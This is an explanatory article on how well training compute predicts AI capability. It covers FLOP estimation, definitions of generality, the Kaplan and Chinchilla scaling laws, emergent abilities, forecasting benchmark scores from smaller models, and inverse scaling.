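# Training compute as a measure of general AI ability: scaling laws and their limits

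## What training compute counts and what general ability means

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it has grown about fourfold each year since 2010. Over the same period, AI models went from labelling photographs to translating, writing software and answering exam questions, often within a single system. Because compute and ability rose together, forecasters use compute to predict the abilities of future models, and lawmakers use it to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Both uses depend on how much one can infer from training compute alone about the range of things a model can do and how well it can do them.

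### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that a training program adjusts. The program feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the program then shifts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training is the long first stage, which uses a very large, general collection of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the program strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Inference is running the finished model, which takes further arithmetic each time.

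Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A single multiplication, for example, is one FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C = 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value, and each of those calculations takes another two operations per parameter.

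Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, can be used to check the formula. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same figure. The formula ignores the arithmetic the network uses to compare tokens with one another, which is a small part of the total for large models processing passages of ordinary length. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N should be the number used per token.

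One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the Llama run would have taken about 200,000 chip-weeks on A100s at top speed. No real run keeps its chips at top speed, so the estimator must also know or guess the fraction achieved. At 40 per cent, the run would have taken about 500,000 chip-weeks.

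Outsiders have to make such guesses for closed models, whose developers often publish neither N nor D. The guesses can easily be off by a factor of two, which equals about six months of growth when the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. An error of that size matters little when comparing models whose compute differs by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it can make a comparison between two rival models released around the same time unreliable. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method of measurement, and they think the exact method matters little while growth is this fast.

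By convention, training compute covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, all inference, and the compute used to train any larger model that supplied training text. Sources disagree on whether to include post-training. Heim and Koessler would exclude it because the known formulas relating compute to performance describe pre-training, and because fine-tuning adds little to the total. They put fine-tuning at usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They also argue that the count would never be final, since downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Under a recital in the European Union's AI Act, however, the total should be cumulative and include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

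The cost shares describe models up to 2024, and developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning. But compute is an imperfect measure of ability even on the older figures, because Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a stage that adds so little to the cost can improve a model that much, two models with the same compute count may differ in ability as much as two models whose counts differ about tenfold.

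### What "general ability" can mean

General ability is harder to define than training compute. People who call a model generally able may mean that its average score is high, that it can do a wide range of tasks, or that it performs about equally well across tasks.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from a distribution of tasks. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, produce averages of this kind, so most research on compute and ability measures some kind of average. The average depends on which tasks are included and how often each comes up. It is also of little use for predicting performance on any single task. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, averaged 79.8 per cent on questions from a well-known American mathematics competition.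 Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this figure does not provide an informed estimate of the model's success on a particular question from the same set, even when one question is plainly easy and another plainly hard.

Range is the concern of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that proposed "Levels of AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper separates two axes. Performance is depth: how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality is breadth: the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The performance axis has five steps above "No AI":

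- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The generality axis has only two positions, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They rate ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but only Emerging. It was already Competent at short essays and simple code, but a general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches over most tasks, and ChatGPT's mathematics and factual accuracy lagged. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks make up "most", or which ones. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally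 intelligent.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the coarse two-level scale of breadth with five levels. A G.1 system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, masters one task and cannot transfer the skill to a neighbouring one. A G.2 system, such as a Waymo self-driving car, masters a family of related tasks. A G.3 system works across several domains that require different cognitive abilities, a G.4 system covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system covers all of them. The paper places both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although it rates Claude, which could use tools, higher on autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it could pursue. So a model can improve a great deal without moving up the scale. The scale also sets no numerical standard for "mastery", and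 a system's level depends heavily on how that is defined.

Evenness of ability is the newest of these concerns in AI evaluation. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single score with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition. Each faculty is scored by the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. They propose this because a system with a serious weakness in one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes unevenness on a much smaller scale, the common experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

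### Two systems with the same average

A numerical example is the easiest way to see how much these meanings can differ. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary agents with equal averages, and this example adapts that comparison. Systems A and B take a test of six tasks, each with four questions, one from each of four subjects.

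| Task | Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | low | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | medium | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | medium | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | high | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 6 | high | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.625 |

If generality is defined as the number of tasks on which a system scores above a threshold, the choice of threshold determines whether A or B is more general. A looks broader at low thresholds. It scores something on every task, while B fails two outright, and it leads by six tasks to four when the threshold is half marks. When the threshold is three-quarters, B leads by four to three.

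Suppose also that A gets every question in the fourth subject wrong, at every level of difficulty. The averages in the table don't show this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the ordinary mean lets strengths in one area make up for severe weakness in another, and recommends a family of means that penalise uneven scores. One of these is the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The geometric mean of the six task scores is 0.61 for A and 0 for B, while that of the four subject scores is 0 for A and 0.62 for B, whose errors fall almost equally on all four subjects. The penalty works as intended in both cases, but which system ranks higher depends on how the examiner sorted the questions.

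Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the sorting by ordering questions by difficulty. They plot ψ(h), the share of questions of difficulty h that a system gets right, as a curve. The area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh, is the system's capability. A second integral, M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh, grows when the successes lie further towards the hard end. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has M = Ψ²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality infinite. If a system fails some easy questions but makes up for them with successes on hard ones, its spread is larger.

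If each band of difficulty in the table is one unit wide, both systems have a capability of 1.875. A gets 62.5 per cent right in every band, which gives it a spread of 1.45 and a generality of 0.69. B gets everything right in the low band, 87.5 per cent in the medium band and nothing in the high band, which gives it a spread of 0.33 and a generality of 3.0. B is much more general on this measure because it covers every subject up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond that. It is also more predictable, since a user who knows how hard a question is can usually tell whether B will answer it correctly.

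The same researchers applied the measure to people, animals and machines, and found that capability and generality were often only weakly correlated. In a test of completing letter series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some difficult series of the type they were built for but missed easy series of other types. Across thirteen combinations of test and subjects, the correlation between capability and generality ranged from −0.32 to 0.92, and in nine of them it was between −0.2 and 0.2. None of the machines was a modern language model, so the figures do not apply directly to such models, but they are a reason not to assume that a system has become more general because it has become more capable.

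The measure also has a weakness, because someone must decide how hard each question is. For 419 programs that classify iris flowers, one way of rating difficulty gave a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality, and another gave 0.11. Its advantage is that it describes a single system, whereas the general factor, a statistical summary of how scores on many tests rise and fall together, describes a whole population. A population with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists.

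### Compute as a proxy

A proxy is a quantity people measure because the one they care about is hard to measure. Compute is an attractive proxy because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler favour using compute in regulation, but call it an imperfect proxy for risk and a crude one for capability.

A proxy can fail because the correlation is weak. Models of the same date and compute then differ widely in ability, for example because some have better data or post-training, so knowing their compute only slightly improves an estimate of their ability. A proxy can also fail because the relation changes over time. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach this year, and better methods halve that next year. Compute might rank models perfectly within each year, but a forecaster or regulator who kept using this year's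 conversion from compute to ability would underrate every later model.

If compute correlates only weakly with ability, the only remedy is to measure something else as well, such as the model's actual performance. If the problem is instead that the relation shifts over time, someone who knows the rate of change can correct for it.

### From arithmetic to use

Inferring general ability from training compute takes three assumptions, each of which could fail independently. The first is that more compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The second is that lower loss raises its scores on tasks people care about, which does not follow automatically because predicting text differs from solving problems. The third is that scores on many tasks rise and fall together closely enough for a single general factor to summarise them. If they do not, "general ability"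 just means whichever average the tester chose.

Finally, that factor should help predict what the model can do in the world. Morris and colleagues give DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as a warning. They rated it Expert for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. Burnell and colleagues likewise insist that developers test a system in the workflow where they plan to use it, even if its cognitive profile is good.

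## How compute lowers prediction error and raises task scores within one training recipe

A training recipe is everything a developer decides about a training run apart from its size: the network design, the mix of text, the tokenizer that cuts the text into tokens, and the training settings. When researchers vary only the size of the run, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, which they can extend to predict the loss of larger runs. Task scores usually rise too, but some rise late and suddenly, and a few fall.

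### Compute and loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large sample of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They found that the loss L of the best model for a given amount of compute C followed a power law:

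L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor divides the loss by the same amount at any starting point. With an exponent of 0.050, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for parameters (exponent 0.076) and for tokens (0.095), but each holds only while the other quantity is plentiful. A larger model gains little if its training text runs short, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between parameters and tokens.

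"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Developers built their largest models in roughly this way. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

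Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. Training programs normally lower the learning rate during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the rate reaches its minimum at the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than they would have been in shorter runs with schedules to match. This made training on less text look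 worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, because the best model size deviates slightly from a power law as compute grows.

### Dividing the compute

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula that has become the standard one, usually known by the name of the model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

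The best division of a budget follows from the formula. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C / 6N. A model with 1 per cent more parameters has a parameter term about α per cent smaller, but it gets 1 per cent fewer tokens, which makes the data term about β per cent larger. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

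D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute, which is the rule of equal proportions. Putting the best N back into the parameter term makes that term shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The best D makes the data term shrink at exactly the same rate, so for a well-divided run:

L − E is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

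The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the average was so small that the program stopped too early. One of the lead researchers on the original work confirmed this. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

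The table compares the original, unrounded constants with the corrected ones. The rows below the constants give the results of the formulas above, using Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for the best model.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
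| Best parameters for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best tokens for Gopher's budget | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |

The correction makes the formula agree with the rest of the original study. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in two other ways. Both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected constants give a ratio of about 18, while the original ones give about 60. The ratio is much less certain for larger runs. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

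A moderate error in the ratio of model size to training tokens raises the loss only slightly. With the corrected constants, a model of half the best size trained on twice as many tokens has only 3 per cent more reducible loss, though making up the difference would take about 18 per cent more compute. Gopher was about four times too large, and a run with a better balance of model size and data could have reached the same loss with roughly half the compute. Compute therefore predicts loss well only when developers divide it sensibly between the two. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

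All of these formulas describe data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet explained why this kind of loss should fall as a power law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local model because the slope varies between experimental settings. The choice of formula also affects predictions. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same grid of training runs. The two predicted the most distant runs about equally well when fitted to the full grid, but when both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of it, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the newer one's.

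### Whether the returns are poor

In the Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord remarks that people in most fields would expect that much extra spending to bring a visible improvement, and would see the need to keep repeating such increases as a sign of failure.

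He adds that the Chinchilla results are less encouraging, because they show the curve of loss against compute flattening. The corrected constants support this. At Gopher's budget they predict a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92, a fall of 2.7 per cent, whereas Kaplan's law predicts a fall of 11 per cent.

Much of the flattening comes from counting loss that no model could remove. If the best possible predictor has a loss of 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.97. Halving the reducible part takes about 49 times the compute with the corrected constants, or 88 times with the original ones. Both are large increases, but far smaller than a millionfold increase.

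The other reply to Ord, which he partly accepts, is that loss is the wrong unit for measuring benefit, and that a model's real-world effects may grow much faster than its loss falls. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla had a slightly lower loss and much higher task scores. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss was lower by 0.08, or about 4 per cent. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Seventy-three forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's results appeared. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4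 per cent.

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in other ways that could have affected the results. It had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text. It also had four times as much training text, which made it more likely to have trained on some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU than on the Wikipedia result. The two models used the same amount of compute, so the 7.6-point gap on MMLU is also evidence against compute as a proxy for ability.

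A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in task scores, partly because loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a model improves on one token in every hundred, raising the probability it gives the right token from 0.05 to 0.90. Its average loss falls by only 0.03, but its test scores could rise a great deal if those tokens contain the answers to test questions.

### Sudden rises in scores

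Task scores can jump suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. The paper lists dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than 2.3 × 10²² FLOP scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply once training compute reached that level. For four- and five-digit numbers, the jump came at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

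Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested trying a different design. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, scored well above chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolating from the GPT-3 and Chinchilla results would have led to the wrong conclusion that more compute doesn't help.

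Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in task scores often come from the researcher's choice of metric. On addition problems, scores jump suddenly when only fully correct answers count. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers instead measured how many digits each model got right, the improvement was gradual.

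Suppose a task has ten equally difficult steps, a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong, and mistakes are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of getting the whole task right is p¹⁰. Suppose also that the loss on each step, −ln p, halves whenever compute grows tenfold.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss per step | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
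|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 71% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 84% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 92% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 65% |

A tester who used 100 problems and gave credit only for whole tasks would probably see no correct answers from the two smallest models and about three from the next. The ability would seem to appear over the next two rows. A tester who scored individual steps would see the largest gain between the two smallest models and could use the first three rows to predict the rest.

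The jump still matters when the metric changes, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a number with most of its digits right. For that person, the larger model can do something the smaller one could not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute only that the jump is unpredictable. To predict the jump in the example, the tester also has to know that the task has ten equal steps, and a task's structure is rarely that obvious in real work.

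Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale a score would start to rise, and they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, where a model does not have to get every part of a long answer right.

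Classification can hide gradual progress in another way. Suppose the probability a model gives the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.34 while one wrong option stays at 0.35. The model still chooses the wrong option every time, but a small further gain would make it choose the correct one. If many questions in a test are close to that point, the score can jump.

That may explain some of the remaining cases, but probably not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes inside small models during training. It also notes that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves allowed that some discontinuities could be genuine. The practical test is whether researchers can forecast a large model's scores from those of smaller models.

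### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Recent attempts at such forecasts have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores directly from compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems that require the model to write out a solution. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at how often a task's score follows a simple curve as the loss falls.

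| | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 runs, up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens | 12 popular benchmarks | Average error of 2.0 percentage points for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | 8 model sizes, 14 million to 12 billion parameters, up to 300 billion tokens | 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks | Forecasts from compute reliable only within about two orders of magnitude |
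| Lourie and colleagues | Models from earlier studies | 46 tasks | 18 tasks (39 per cent) follow a simple curve |

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple used the formula −ln Q = A / C^α, where Q is a model's accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The ten-step example follows the same formula because its −ln Q is ten times the loss per step, so it also halves whenever compute grows tenfold. One formula can therefore describe the flat start, the steep middle and the levelling off near a perfect score.

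They fitted it to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and tested it on larger ones. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of school science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems. In a separate comparison, they tested the more common two-stage method, which predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used in the second stage, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage, which the second stage magnifies.

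These forecasts are good, but they extend over only a factor of 6.7 in compute, or about sixteen months of growth when the largest runs grow fourfold a year. The largest models in the study used about a thousandth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such results are noisy, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve alone. They say that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast over a wider range, in which the company predicted the results of a coding test from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute.

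Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested how far ahead in compute such forecasts work. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with saved copies from many stages of training, and tried to predict the largest model's results from progressively smaller ones. When a model had one attempt at each GSM8K problem, or 100 attempts of which at least one had to succeed, forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. When the fit used only smaller models than these, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

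Allowing more attempts also made performance appear to improve faster with compute, even for the same models on the same problems. The exponent rose from about 0.12 for a single attempt to 0.375 for 10,000.

The same study found that a law based on the probability a model gives to a correct reference solution could be fitted to models with much less compute. Its constants stayed stable even when those models had a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. The law is also of limited use for planning a training run, because developers can't measure that probability until the model exists and would first have to predict it from compute.

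### Regular averages and irregular tasks

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, changed direction or got steadily worse. These irregular tasks, like the others, came from well-known benchmarks.

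The original study of those 46 tasks, by Gadre and colleagues, found that scores scale reliably. As Krajewski and colleagues point out, that study looked at the error averaged over tasks, which falls along a nearly straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. Both findings can be true because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out in an average. If general ability means an average over many tasks, a law fitted to small models may predict it fairly well. A regulator worried about one particular ability has much less reason to rely on such a law, because that ability may be among the irregular ones.

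Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers test the models. Lourie and colleagues compared two teams' results on the same ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores changed direction while the other's followed a clean curve, although both teams had trained on some of the same text datasets. The teams used different model designs, question wording and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's scores seemed to have no trend only because its models were too similar in loss. The trend was visible in the other team's results because its models covered a wider range of losses.

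Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their claim to current practice, and think better measurement methods might overcome some of the difficulties. They also relied on data from only two projects, which may share biases. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues note that none of the 46 tasks required a model to write a long answer, although most people now use these systems that way.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

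On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that offered up to $100,000 for the strongest examples. The organisers wanted to find such failures because large models were coming into wide use. Each entrant submitted a set of questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on the questions.

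Many of the declines reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven tasks from the contest, scores fell at first and then recovered as the models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on every task either recovered or stayed flat. When the prompt asked for intermediate steps of reasoning, many of the scores that had dipped and recovered rose steadily instead. A falling curve can therefore mislead a forecaster, just as the flat curve on Word in Context did.

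Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 115 benchmark problems in four model families, which include Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9 per cent in the scientific part of MMLU to 11.3 per cent in BoolQ. With so many individual problems, larger models will do worse on some by chance. The very large average effect reported on the 115 problems is also partly a result of selecting problems on which the effect occurred. The study is good evidence that more compute doesn't improve every answer, but weaker evidence that any whole ability declines.

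### Applying one recipe's law to another developer's model

A developer can use scaling laws to plan its next run because it knows its own recipe. An outsider who knows only how much compute another developer used can infer much less from them. The constants in Kaplan's law depend on the tokenizer and, according to Kaplan and colleagues, have no fundamental meaning. A tokenizer that split the same text into half as many tokens would double the loss per token for an equally good model, because each token would carry twice as much of the text. So two developers' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and in the same units.

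Even then, a model with lower loss may be less able. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. For a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to score better when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to score better when they measured it on computer code.

The mix of training text can also determine whether a model acquires an ability. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with models trained only on C4. Their formula still fitted the scores on eight general tasks, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics at budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A law fitted to those models could not have predicted what the same compute could achieve with a different mix.

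The formula that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models' GSM8K results has a floor of about 2 in the negative log of the success rate for a single attempt. Taken literally, no amount of compute would raise the success rate above e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. In Krajewski's main experiment, a tenth of the training tokens came from a collection of mathematical reasoning, and the reported errors imply that the largest models scored near 58 per cent on GSM8K. Those models were trained with between about a quarter and twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. The two teams tested their models differently, which may explain part of the gap, but the apparent ceiling was clearly specific to the Pythia training recipe.

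Scaling laws from different teams also disagree outside the range of the experiments they were fitted to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared several and found similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, but strong disagreement below and above that range. The largest models now use thousands of times more compute than 10²² FLOP. Most of these laws also describe models that have only been pre-trained, while the models people use have had extensive post-training, which Krajewski and colleagues warn can change the scores.

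## How well compute predicts scores across different developers' models

Outsiders who don't know developers' training recipes can still plot published scores from many developers' models against estimated compute. These models differ in design, training text and release date, so a curve fitted to their scores is less precise than a scaling law for a single recipe. But it suits most forecasters and regulators, who know roughly how much compute a model used and little else about how its developer trained it.

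### Early curves

Owen (2023), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested how well smaller models' scores could predict those of the largest models. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 model designs and five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its numbers of parameters and training tokens, then calculated how much compute a run with the ideal balance of the two would need to reach that loss. Gopher, for example, would count as a run with about half its actual compute. To make the predictions, Owen fitted an S-shaped curve relating test scores to this adjusted compute.

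Owen's predictions of overall scores were wrong by 6 percentage points on average when made one order of magnitude of compute ahead. Krajewski and colleagues, working within a single training recipe, had an average error of 2.0 points over a slightly shorter distance. Owen's errors grew with distance, and the method needed models that had already made some progress on a test. Individual tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. The error was below 10 per cent for more than half of the tasks, but some predictions were much further off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Owen also forecast that models would reach 80 per cent on BIG-Bench, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of adjusted compute, with a 90 per cent chance that they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶.

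Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Owen's study, later plotted scores on two harder tests against training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they handled the question format incorrectly. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

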